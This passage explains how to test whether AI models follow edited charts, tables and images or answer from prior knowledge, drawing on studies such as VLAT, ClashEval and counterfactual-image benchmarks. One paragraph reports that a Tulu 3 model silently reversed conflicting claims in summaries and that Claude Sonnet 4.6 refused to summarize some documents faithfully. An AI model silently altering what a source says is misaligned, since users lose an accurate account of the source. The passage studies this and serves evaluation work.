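In SciClaimEval, the original evidence usually comes from papers that few people have read. Other tests use charts about familiar subjects, where a model is more likely to know the real answer. Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, modified the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which was designed for people and has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 charts on subjects such as oil prices and internet speeds. They redrew the charts with random data, adjusted some to show a trend, and made sure the correct answers differed from the original ones. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) describes this as a template for new tests, which researchers need because models can memorize a published one.

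Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini each question 120 times, with the options in different orders. GPT-4 beat random guessing on only 25 of the 53 questions and Gemini on 24. The two models beat the average person on 14 and 15. Some of the scores were far below chance:

| Question | People, original chart | GPT-4, new chart | Gemini, new chart | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which Asian country has the fastest internet? | 98% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
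| In which month was oil cheapest? | 97% | 2% | 22% | 25% |
| Which company has the smallest share of the smartphone market? | 98% | 0% | 30% | 25% |
| Is Lenovo's share larger than Samsung's? | 100% | 0% | 43% | 50% |

A model that couldn't read the charts and guessed at random would be right about a quarter of the time on most questions. A score near zero means the model kept choosing a wrong answer, as it would if it remembered the real-world answer. Consistently misreading the charts in the same way could also produce a score near zero, but two other results suggest that the models relied on prior knowledge. They were not reliably more accurate with the chart than with the question alone, and removing contextual information from the charts tended to make them more accurate, especially GPT-4.

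The comparison with people is less reliable because people saw the original charts, while the models saw the new ones. Hong and colleagues also had no control that kept the correct answers unchanged, such as charts redrawn with the original data. Some of the models' errors may therefore have come from the new drawings or from values that were harder to read.

Removing images has exposed a related weakness in medical tests. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks. In one example, a model chose the correct answer even though the image was missing and the options had been reordered. In another, a model without the image made up a visual explanation for its answer. Newer models scored higher but could be as fragile as older ones, or more so. As with a claim-only baseline, though, a correct answer without the image doesn't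 show that the model would ignore the image if it had one.

In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 15 newer models both the original VLAT and the version by Hong and colleagues. On the random data, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 88.5%. Lee and colleagues let the models decline to answer, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of GPT-4 and the older Gemini, but that difference can't explain such a large improvement.

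Most models still did worse on the random data than on the original charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each lost about 6 points, while GPT-5.5 fell from 80.1% to 66.2%. The prompt made a large difference. When Lee and colleagues asked the models to describe the chart and write out its values before answering, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% on the random data and Grok 4.3 rose from 33.5% to 72.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 79.6% to 73.2%. For models with adjustable reasoning, the researchers used the lowest setting to make the results more repeatable, so scores may be better at higher settings.

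Random data don't always contradict what a model knows, since no model has memorized the heights and weights in a made-up scatterplot, for instance. Lee and colleagues therefore built a second test of 48 questions about well-known facts, with charts that deliberately contradict them. For example, a chart of the planets could swap the sizes of Mars and Jupiter, and the question could ask which is larger. Each question has one option that matches the chart and another that matches the real world.

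They added two controls. In one, the chart and its data stayed the same, but neutral placeholders replaced the names that revealed the subject. In the other, the model saw the question without a chart. The table shows how often some of the models chose each answer:

| Model | Chart's answer, neutral names | Chart's answer, real names | Real-world answer, real names | Real-world answer, no chart |
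|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 79% | 14% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 64% | 31% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 49% | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 49% | 38% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 38% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 33% | 54% | 85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 17% | 60% | 64% |

The version with neutral names works like a label-preserving control, because the correct reading of the chart is the same in both versions. Difficulty in reading the charts is only part of the problem, since all 15 models gave the chart's answer less often when the real names were present. The drop was 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26 for GPT-5.5 and 39 for Llama 4 Maverick. Differences in knowledge don't explain the gap between these three models, which were about equally good at giving the real-world answer without a chart.

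The failure that Hong and colleagues found is now small in the best of these models but still large in others. Lee and colleagues also calculated an index of whether each model follows the chart or the facts more strongly, adjusted for its scores on the two controls. Four of the 15 models clearly favored the chart and five clearly favored the facts. The test had only 48 questions, too few to tell which way the other six models, including GPT-5.5, lean.

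Thirty people took the same test without being told that the charts were false. They gave the chart's answer 61% of the time, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 91%. But they chose the real-world answer less often than they would have by guessing, and the index favored the chart for all thirty. So people misread these charts fairly often but rarely answered from prior knowledge instead, whereas Grok 4.3 and Llama 4 Maverick relied on prior knowledge for more than half of their answers.

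Telling a model to treat the chart's data as true helped in many cases. Qwen3-VL-32B went from clearly favoring real-world facts to favoring the chart, and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the chart more closely. The instruction had no detectable benefit for GPT-5.5. On a question about whether IBM's quarterly revenue was larger than Facebook's, GPT-5.5 always gave the chart's answer with neutral names and did so 97% of the time with the real names. After the instruction, it gave that answer only 29% of the time.

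## Finding out why a verdict did not change

When a model repeats its verdict after a label-changing edit, it may have answered from a prior. But it may also have misread the edited chart, or it may answer "supported" to almost any claim. The edit could be faulty too, in which case the old verdict is still correct. All of these raise persistence in the same way, so the tester needs other checks to tell them apart. (A model can also read the new values correctly and reject them as an error, which is sometimes reasonable.)

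Suppose a table lists Everest at 8,849 meters and K2 at 8,611. A tester swaps the two names, and a model still labels the claim "Everest is higher than K2" as "supported".

### A check for each cause

The tester should first ask someone who doesn't know the intended answer to judge the edited item, because the other checks are pointless if the label is wrong. For example, the tester may have swapped whole rows by mistake, which leaves Everest at 8,849. Faulty edits like this can account for a larger share of a better model's failures. In the earlier example with 160 correct first verdicts, suppose 8 of the edits did not change the correct answer. If a model persists on 56 items, these edits explain at most one in seven of its failures. If a better model persists on only 16, they could explain half. The tester should also inspect some of the apparent successes, because a model that changes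 its verdict after a faulty edit gets credit for a mistake.

To check for misreading, the tester asks the model what height the table gives for Everest. This should happen in a separate conversation, since writing out the values can change a model's answers, as it did in the chart test by Lee and colleagues. If the model answers 8,611, it can read the table, and its wrong verdict probably has another cause. If it answers 8,849, the answer may come from memory, but the model may also have read the wrong row, because 8,849 is still in the table next to K2. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by lowering Everest to 8,500 instead of swapping the names. The claim is still false, but 8,849 no longer appears in the table, so a model that gives that height must have got it from memory.

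To check for a prior, the tester asks the model for a verdict on the claim alone. With two labels, this verdict will often match the original one by chance, so a match on a single item means little. The tester therefore compares how often the model persists when the two verdicts match and when they differ. Suppose they match on 100 of the 160 items, and the model persists on 50 of these but on only 6 of the other 60. The model then persists 50% of the time where the prior favors the old verdict and 10% of the time where it favors the new one, which is good evidence that the prior matters.

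Asking about the claim without the table can't show whether a model is relying on prior knowledge or habitually answering "supported", because a model with that habit will also answer "supported" when there is no table. Comparing the two directions of edit can separate them. The habit keeps the verdict unchanged only when the correct answer changes from supported to refuted, while prior knowledge can keep it unchanged in both directions. For example, after the names Everest and K2 are swapped in a table of heights, a model that relies on what it knows about the mountains still answers "supported" to "Everest is higher than K2" and "refuted" to "K2 is higher than Everest".

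The table below shows what to expect if each cause acts alone. The last column is for a version of the test that replaces Everest and K2 with invented names.

| Cause | Verdict without the table | Height read out for Everest after the swap | Verdict on "K2 is higher than Everest" after the swap | With invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Supported | 8,611 | Refuted (wrong) | Follows the edit |
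| Misreading | Either | Wrong | Often wrong | Still persists |
| Habit of answering "supported" | Supported | 8,611 | Supported (correct) | Still persists |
| Faulty edit (whole rows swapped) | Either | 8,849, as in the table | Refuted (correct) | Still persists |

Real failures are often less clear, because a prior can decide the verdict when the model's reading is uncertain. Keeping only the items that the model can definitely read can reduce this problem. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures of everyday objects in unusual colors, such as a blue strawberry. It analyzes only the items for which a model names the altered color when asked what it sees and the usual color when asked what is typical. These answers show that the model can see the change and has a prior against it.

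### Replacing familiar names with invented ones

A verdict on the claim alone can reveal a prior, but it can't prove that the prior caused the failure. The tester can check this by removing the prior and seeing whether the failure goes away. In the example, the tester changes the mountains' names to Orvane and Teskil in both the table and the claim, and keeps the heights the same. Because the new names are invented, the model can't rely on memory to decide which mountain is higher.

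The tester then makes the same edits with both sets of names. If a model follows 60% of the edits with familiar names and 90% with invented ones, most of its failures with familiar names depend on the names. If the second figure is only 62%, the failures probably come from misreading, a habit or faulty items. The neutral placeholders in Lee and colleagues' charts were a control of this kind.

Invented names can also suggest an answer. A model might expect a method called TurboNet to beat one called BasicNet, for example, so the tester should choose neutral names and assign them at random. The tester should also use the new names in the caption and notes. Renaming only keeps the model from using what it knows about the named things. The model may still assume that claims containing "not" are false, or that the method marked "ours" is best.

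Unfamiliar content may also be harder to reason about. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares realistic, arbitrary and nonsense versions of the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Models were more likely to answer the realistic versions correctly than the arbitrary ones. With tables, this effect could lower a model's score on the invented names even before any edit. The tester should therefore report accuracy on the unedited items for both sets of names, and compare follow rates only on items the model judged correctly with both sets before the edit.

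Testing only familiar items can also hide an effect that would show up on invented ones. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters in words, with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning helped on invented words, which the models could not answer from memory, but made no difference on a control item. If the test had used only familiar words, reasoning might have seemed useless for this task. The two Claude models were right every time, with or without reasoning.

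Researchers working with text had earlier replaced names for the opposite purpose, to create a conflict with the model's prior. Longpre and colleagues selected questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or location, and replaced every occurrence of that answer in the passage. Because they knew each answer's type, they could choose a substitute that made sense, such as replacing Germany with Taiwan rather than with a date in a passage about a war.

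The method also links each answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database that includes information such as the entity's popularity. A tester can use popularity to estimate roughly how strong a model's prior is. If prior knowledge causes persistence, persistence should be highest for the best-known names, lower for obscure ones and lowest for invented ones. Misreading should not follow this order unless the familiar names are also harder to read.

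### The same numbers as a skin-cream trial and a gun ban

Psychologists used a similar design to study people. In an experiment on 1,111 American adults, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, kept the numbers in a table the same and changed its subject. Some participants saw the results of a fictional trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
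|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw the four counts without the percentages and had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't. The correct answer is that users were more likely to get worse, since 223 of the 298 users improved (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (84%). The cream appears to work because many more users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better, but there were also more users overall.

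Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts, comparing 223 with 75 or comparing 223 with 107, give the wrong answer. For other participants, they swapped the column headings and left the numbers in place. In that version, 75 of the 298 users improved (25%), compared with 21 of the 128 non-users (16%), so the cream helped, but a reader using either shortcut would conclude that it did harm.

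The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of cities. The rows showed whether cities had banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. The researchers swapped these headings too, so the correct answer in one version was that crime was more likely to go down in cities with a ban, and in the other that it was more likely to go up. Each person saw only one of the four versions.

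Overall, 59% of the participants answered incorrectly, which is worse than guessing. The table was difficult even in the skin-cream versions, where politics played no part. Kahan and colleagues had given everyone a test of *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Only 48% of people in the top half on this test interpreted the skin-cream results correctly, compared with about 75% of those in the top tenth. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on these versions.

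In the gun-ban versions, liberal Democrats were more likely to be right when the data showed that bans reduced crime, and conservative Republicans were more likely to be right when the data showed the opposite. This gap was larger among people who were good with numbers. Using a statistical model of the results, Kahan and colleagues estimated that having politics that matched the correct answer gave people an advantage of 25 points if they had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points if they had answered seven.

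They proposed that people stop when a shortcut gives an answer they like, but work harder when it gives one they dislike. Since only numerate people can find the correct answer by working harder, numeracy should help mainly when the correct answer is welcome. The estimates fit this account. When the data showed that bans reduced crime, numerate liberals were 32 points more likely to be right than less numerate liberals. When the data showed that bans increased crime, they were 11 points more likely to be right, which could be due to chance. For conservatives, the advantage was 21 points when the correct answer was welcome and 3 when it wasn't.

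One result did not depend on party. People with average political views and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that gun bans increased crime than when it showed that they reduced it. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected the ban not to work. A tester who used only the gun-ban tables might mistake this kind of expectation for a habit of choosing one answer.

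Later studies support the finding that politics affects how people read the table, but most do not support the claim that numeracy increases this effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication, six failures and three with mixed results. The original researchers had argued that replications might have failed because they used small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and published their analysis plan in advance. They used the original numbers and five political topics, including gun control, health care and taxes.

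Participants were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched their politics. More numerate people did better, and by the same amount whether or not the answer matched their politics. On gun control alone, the effect of politics was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the original finding.

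The original experiment also could not distinguish loyalty to a political group from ordinary belief. A conservative may reject data that support a gun ban to avoid disagreeing with friends, or because everything they have read suggests that bans don't work. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs and found separate effects of about 8 points for politics and 6 points for belief.

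How hard the table is to read also matters. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023) found in an experiment that people's first conclusions about such numbers favored their ideology, but that this bias fell significantly when the problem was simplified. If the same is true of models, a blurry chart may increase persistence by giving the prior more influence, even when the model can read the chart well enough to judge neutral claims. Comparing familiar and invented names on both the blurry chart and a clear one would test this.

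### Language models and motivated reasoning

Researchers have also asked whether language models show politically motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which models given a persona, such as a political affiliation or an occupation, showed biases like those of people. They tested ten models without personas by repeating four studies in which people had judged policies and arguments. The prompts included the cues that had influenced people, such as the name of the party supporting a policy, or a warning that participants would have to justify their party preference.

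None of the models' average opinions strongly matched the human pattern. The evidence is incomplete because several models often declined to give an opinion, and Pate and colleagues had to leave them out of some comparisons. And because the four studies measured opinions, they don't show whether a model would misread a table whose result conflicts with its prior.

A tester can study this directly by giving a model all four versions of the table of counts. This improves on the human experiment, where each person saw only one version. If the model uses either shortcut, it will be wrong on all four. If it compares the percentages but is biased toward the answer that gun bans reduce crime, it will be wrong only when the data show that they increase it. The tester can then add a liberal or conservative persona and see whether the errors move from one gun-ban table to the other while the skin-cream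 answers stay the same.

The original numbers are a poor choice for this test because models may have seen them in training. McGill OSS's *When Numbers Get Politicized* explains the puzzle and gives the solution, and *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* prints the same four numbers. It is easy to make new ones. For example, if 180 users got better and 60 got worse, while 85 non-users got better and 15 got worse, both shortcuts still give the wrong answer, because 75% of users improved compared with 85% of non-users.

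### Animals with an extra leg

Vision tests have done more than table tests to separate priors from misreading. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues changed one element in pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. Their neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", avoided a problem with earlier tests, whose questions often contained the false statement the model was supposed to reject.

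Gemini 2.0 Flash drew 100 well-known animal species from the side and then added a leg to each. People checked the results and kept 91, of which 23 were birds with three legs and 68 were mammals with five. The researchers altered logos in a similar way and used code to make flags, chess positions and game boards. They also made grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered ones was much lower:

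| Picture | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos | Shapes in the logo changed | 6% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26% |

Vo and colleagues report an overall average score of 17%, which falls to 11% without the task on optical illusions. On that task, the models scored 51% on a mixture of original and altered yes/no questions. They were right 78% of the time on the originals and 24% of the time after a change that reversed the answer.

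About 76% of the models' answers matched the usual fact, such as four legs for a dog. For the animals, 94% of the wrong answers did. A model could answer "four" because it relied on a prior or because it overlooked the fifth leg. Whenever an edit adds or removes one element, both errors give the same answer, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

Faulty pictures can't be the main cause of the errors on the animals, because people could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. A habit of answering "yes" can't be the main cause either, because the same models also failed the counting questions. That habit could, however, have produced much of the drop in accuracy on questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", where Vo and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 100% on the original pictures to 25% on the altered ones.

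To test the prior more directly, the researchers added the subject's name to the altered pictures, for example by writing "Adidas" above the logo with four stripes. The logo was no harder to see, but accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. When they removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched the usual fact fell from 76% to 35%. They conclude that the background prompts a model to give the familiar answer, but an object may also be easier to see without a background. The share of usual answers fell by 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21, so about half of them seem to have been replaced by other wrong answers. The models apparently had trouble counting even when they relied less on the prior.

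The patterned grids support the same conclusion. Vo and colleagues invented them for the test, so the models could not have memorized the correct numbers. Accuracy was only 22%, and in 56% of the wrong answers, the model gave the number that would have fit the surrounding pattern. A model's expectations can therefore come from the picture itself, and replacing familiar names in a chart would not remove those expectations. For example, if every line in a chart rises except one, a model may report that the odd one rises too.

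Other evidence suggests that the models had the information they needed, at least for the animals. A simple classifier recovered the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the part of a model that processes images. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) compares models' scores on the altered pictures with their scores on a version of the counting task designed to avoid the bias. Two small Qwen models got none of the altered animals right, but in the unbiased version they scored almost perfectly on animals and about 65% on the other objects. So poor counting explains little of their failure on animals but may explain more of their failure on logos or flags.

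Training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals raised the two models' scores on the altered animals from zero to between 22% and 35%. Gains on other objects were smaller and less consistent. The models seem to have learned to count legs in unusual pictures without relying less on priors in general.

### Giving the model help or more attempts

If a model can detect the change but its prior knowledge overrides it, a hint might correct the answer without altering the picture. Vo and colleagues told models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image, but accuracy barely improved. They also gave o4-mini examples of animals with abnormal numbers of legs, along with the correct counts, but this did not help, and o4-mini sometimes responded that the examples might be wrong.

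Examples worked better in a later study of other models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that, across five tasks, examples raised accuracy on pictures that conflict with a prior by 27 points for Qwen3-VL 235B and by 15 points for the smaller Qwen3-VL 32B. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. A few examples are unlikely to improve a model's vision, so many of the earlier errors probably came from the prior. An improvement is therefore good evidence of a prior. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because examples helped less when the model's visual ability was weak, and a model may also discount the examples, as o4-mini sometimes did.

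Vo and colleagues found that, on a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models wrote longer chains of reasoning, then fell as the chains grew longer still. Tools for cropping and zooming could have made small details easier to see, but o4-mini used its tools on only 30% of the questions. Its accuracy was 23% without tools and 25% with them.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the correct answer ever appears. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) did this with three models and pictures that contradict common sense. Going from one attempt to eight raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 points and lowered the chance that every attempt gave the common-sense answer by 14 to 18 points. The paper concludes that the models had detected the evidence but the prior had suppressed it.

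This evidence is weaker than it appears, because more attempts also help a model that is guessing. A model that could not see the picture and gave the unusual answer at random 5% of the time would have a 34% chance of giving it at least once in eight attempts. To rule this out, the tester can ask the same question eight times about the unaltered picture. If the model gives the unusual answer just as often there, it is guessing, but if it gives that answer mainly with the altered picture, it must be getting some information from the change.

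Vo and colleagues found similarly poor results for two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that, in a different test, GPT-5 scored 78% on original pictures and 47% on altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 71% to 47%. Since both models made many errors on the originals, ordinary misreading probably explains some of their failures on the altered versions. But the errors shifted towards the familiar answer, most strongly in counting. Showing a model both pictures helped in many cases but did not remove the problem. Testers can use this method when they suspect that a model overlooked a small edit, although comparing two pictures adds its own difficulty.

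When a model gets a counting question wrong, the tester can record which wrong number it gave. *CounterCount* (2026), a test of 16 models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, separates wrong answers that match the usual number from other errors. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" can be wrong in only one way, so it doesn't provide this information. If a model gives the same verdict on a claim after the chart is edited, the tester can ask an open question about the same values. For the claim "firm A sold more than firm B in 2023", the tester would ask how much each firm sold. If the model reports the original sales figures and they appear nowhere in the edited chart, it is probably answering from memory. If it reports other wrong figures, it has probably misread the chart.

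## When keeping the original verdict is reasonable

A model that knows Everest is higher than K2 might see K2 listed as higher in a table where the two names were swapped, and conclude that the table is wrong. If it answers "supported" to "Everest is higher than K2", its verdict doesn't match the label, but its belief about the mountains is correct. Whether the answer is a mistake depends on what the tester asked.

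### Two questions about the same chart

Whether a chart supports a claim is a different question from whether the claim is true, because the chart is only one piece of evidence about the world. After the swap, the chart no longer supports the claim, but the claim is still true. A prompt such as "use the table to decide whether the claim is correct" could mean either question.

Evidence edits test the first question because they change the chart but not the facts about the world. SciClaimEval tests this question too. Ho and colleagues explain that their task checks whether a paper agrees with its own tables and figures, whereas general fact-checking compares claims with outside knowledge. *SciLens* (2026), a system for the same dataset, states explicitly that the verdict must follow from the table or figure provided, regardless of how plausible the claim is or what the rest of the paper reports.

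### How far one chart should move a reader

For the second question, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a chart should change a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of a claim, which is odds of 19 to 1, and then sees a chart that contradicts it. A chart like this appears 90% of the time if the claim is false and 10% of the time if it is true, since charts sometimes contain mistakes. The chart is nine times as likely if the claim is false, so the reader should divide the odds by nine:

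19 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 2.1

Odds of 2.1 to 1 are a probability of about 68%. The reader should be much less confident but should still think the claim is probably true. The same chart has a different effect on readers who start with other beliefs:

| Confidence before | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
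| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 111 to 1 | 99.1% |

Anyone who was more than 90% sure of the claim beforehand should keep the verdict "true". For a reader who started at 95%, a second chart that independently contradicts the claim would lower confidence to about 19%. The second chart would add little if both copied the same faulty source.

The verdict alone doesn't show whether a reader has used the chart. A reader who goes from 95% to 68% has taken it into account, but still answers "true", as does one who ignores it and stays at 95%. A tester can tell them apart by asking for a probability before and after they see the chart. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures such changes as shifts in the logarithm of the odds, which don't depend on the starting belief. In every row of the table above, the odds change by the same factor of nine.

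How much the chart should change the reader's belief depends on where the reader thinks it came from. If the reader knows that a tester swaps the names whether or not the claim is true, the chart is equally likely in both cases and shouldn't change the reader's belief.

Bayes' rule can also justify some hesitation about the first question, if the model might have misread the table. Suppose 95% of the claims in published papers agree with their tables, and a model misreads one table in ten. When it reads a table as refuting a claim, the same arithmetic gives a 68% chance that the table actually supports it. In a test where half the claims are refuted, that chance is only 10%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how often claims and tables disagree in real papers. A tester can remove this reason to keep the original verdict by telling the model that about half the claims are refuted.

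### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how models weigh a document against what they already know. They wrote more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. They asked each model the questions first without the documents, then with documents in which they had altered the answer by different amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved dates by up to a century. They altered names and places at three levels. Miami, for example, became Fort Lauderdale, the invented "Marisole" or the absurd "Miameme".

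ClashEval scores answers against the real world, so a model that repeats an altered value is wrong. A follow rate would count the same behavior as a success. The table shows what six models did when only their own answer was correct and when only the document was:

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Adopted the document's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
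| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama-3 | 21% | 53% | 79% |

Claude Opus adopted wrong answers about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted corrections just as often. It was therefore selective about when to keep its original answer, which a test containing only false documents could not have shown.

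The further a value was from the truth, the less likely models were to adopt it, but they still accepted some unsafe values. In one example, the document gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 30 mg, and GPT-4o had answered 20 mg without seeing the document. When the dose in the document was altered, GPT-4o rejected 300 mg but accepted 45 mg.

Wu and colleagues also found that the three models whose word probabilities are available were less likely to switch to the document's answer when they gave their original answer a higher probability. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to switch, depending on the subject and model. Bayes' rule predicts an effect in this direction, but the effect is modest. Even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the switching rate by only 45 points.

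Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between a model's answers with and without the document by comparing its confidence in each, relative to its usual level. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also became about four times as likely to keep a wrong answer when the document was right.

### Newer models

Models still rely more on a document when they have less prior knowledge of its subject. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about dated news events and supplied passages that were true, false or missing the answer. Their basic prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 43% of the events before its training data ended and 92% of those after. For o4-mini, the figures were 34% and 81%. DeepSeek-V3's figures differed much less, at 80% and 93%, so it often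 adopted the false answer even when its training data could have included the true one. The earlier and later events also differ in topic and difficulty, which may explain part of these gaps.

The form of the contradiction also matters. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), the early finding that models repeat memorized answers despite contrary evidence came from tests that crudely swapped names, and later models readily accepted false evidence that was coherent and convincing. A model may therefore have good reason to discount an edited chart whose caption still reports the old result.

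A model may sometimes keep its verdict for reasons that have little to do with the particular document. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that shifting a model's internal state along a single direction could make it rely more on the document or more on its memory. The same direction worked for different kinds of facts and for tasks that involved following rules. This suggests that models generally lean toward one source or the other, in addition to any weighing of the particular case.

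### Error or caution

People who count persistence as an error can argue that it defeats the purpose of the verdicts. A reviewer who uses a model to check whether a paper's table agrees with its text will miss a misprint in the table if the model answers "supported" because it relies on the true value from its training. Automatic grading has the same problem. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o had to check an answer against a reference answer. The answer followed its source passage, which recommended absurd toothache remedies such as motor oil, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

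Summarizing is another task where a model should report what a source contains, even if it is false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which agreed with what models believe in one document and conflicted with it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized the conflicting documents faithfully 67% of the time, 32 percentage points less often than the agreeing ones. On documents about health, science and social bias, it often refused openly. One version of the open model Tulu 3 instead reversed the claim in 47% of its summaries of conflicting documents on these subjects, without telling the reader. Repeating a verdict of "supported" is similar, because it doesn't show the reader that the model disagrees with the table.

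Keeping the original verdict can be reasonable when the user wants to know what is true, because documents contain mistakes. A model that followed every edit would also repeat misprinted drug doses. The edited table of mountains is wrong, so a model that relies on its memory instead of the table gives a more accurate answer.

These arguments are about different questions, so both can be right. If the prompt clearly asks what the table shows, repeating the original verdict is an error, even if the model has good reasons to doubt the table. It could say that the table refutes the claim and add that the table looks wrong. If the prompt asks whether the claim is true, the original verdict may still be correct. If the prompt is ambiguous, the tester can't tell which question the model answered and shouldn't count an unchanged verdict as a failure to read the table.

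### Prompts that separate the two

A prompt for the first question could read: "Judge only whether the table, as printed, supports the claim. The table may differ from what you know." Clear instructions can be very effective. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models followed a contradicting document 95% to 99% of the time when the prompt told them to. But when Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, it still scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with the model. When they told it to use only its own knowledge, a plausible false passage lowered its accuracy from 89% to 34%. A tester therefore can't assume that the model answered the question in the prompt.

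Small differences in a prompt's wording can also affect whether a model follows a document or keeps its own answer. Wu and colleagues compared a prompt that demanded strict adherence to the document with one that invited "reasonable judgment". With the second prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and its choice depended more on how confident it was in its own answer.

Asking models to be careful can have the opposite effect. Lai and Huang's "Verify" prompt told models to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from it or abstain. On events from before the models' training data ended, this made all five models adopt more false answers. The rate rose from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1 and from 34% to 87% for o4-mini. In a separate comparison on later events, simply telling o4-mini to give the passage priority raised its rate from 82% to 97%. With the "Verify"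 prompt the rate was slightly lower, at 96%, so the check itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison isn't exact.

A different prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told models to put their own knowledge first. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under "Verify". In *CounterCount*, however, telling models that counts might be unusual made them rely more on the picture. Because warnings about false sources and warnings about surprising facts have opposite effects, a neutral test should avoid both or try each.

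The most direct way to separate caution from error is to ask both questions about the same edited item. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) does this with 3,049 altered images, scoring each model once on following the image and once on following its prior knowledge. For "Everest is higher than K2" after the names are swapped, the answers could be:

| Does the table support the claim? | Is the claim true? | Likely explanation |
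|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model read the table and kept its belief |
| No | No | The model read the table and believed it |
| Yes | Yes | The model misread the table or answered from a prior |
| Yes | No | The model misread the table, or its answers are inconsistent |

Only the answers in the third and fourth rows are errors on the first question. The answer in the second row is a poor one about Everest but might be sensible about an unfamiliar method in a new paper.

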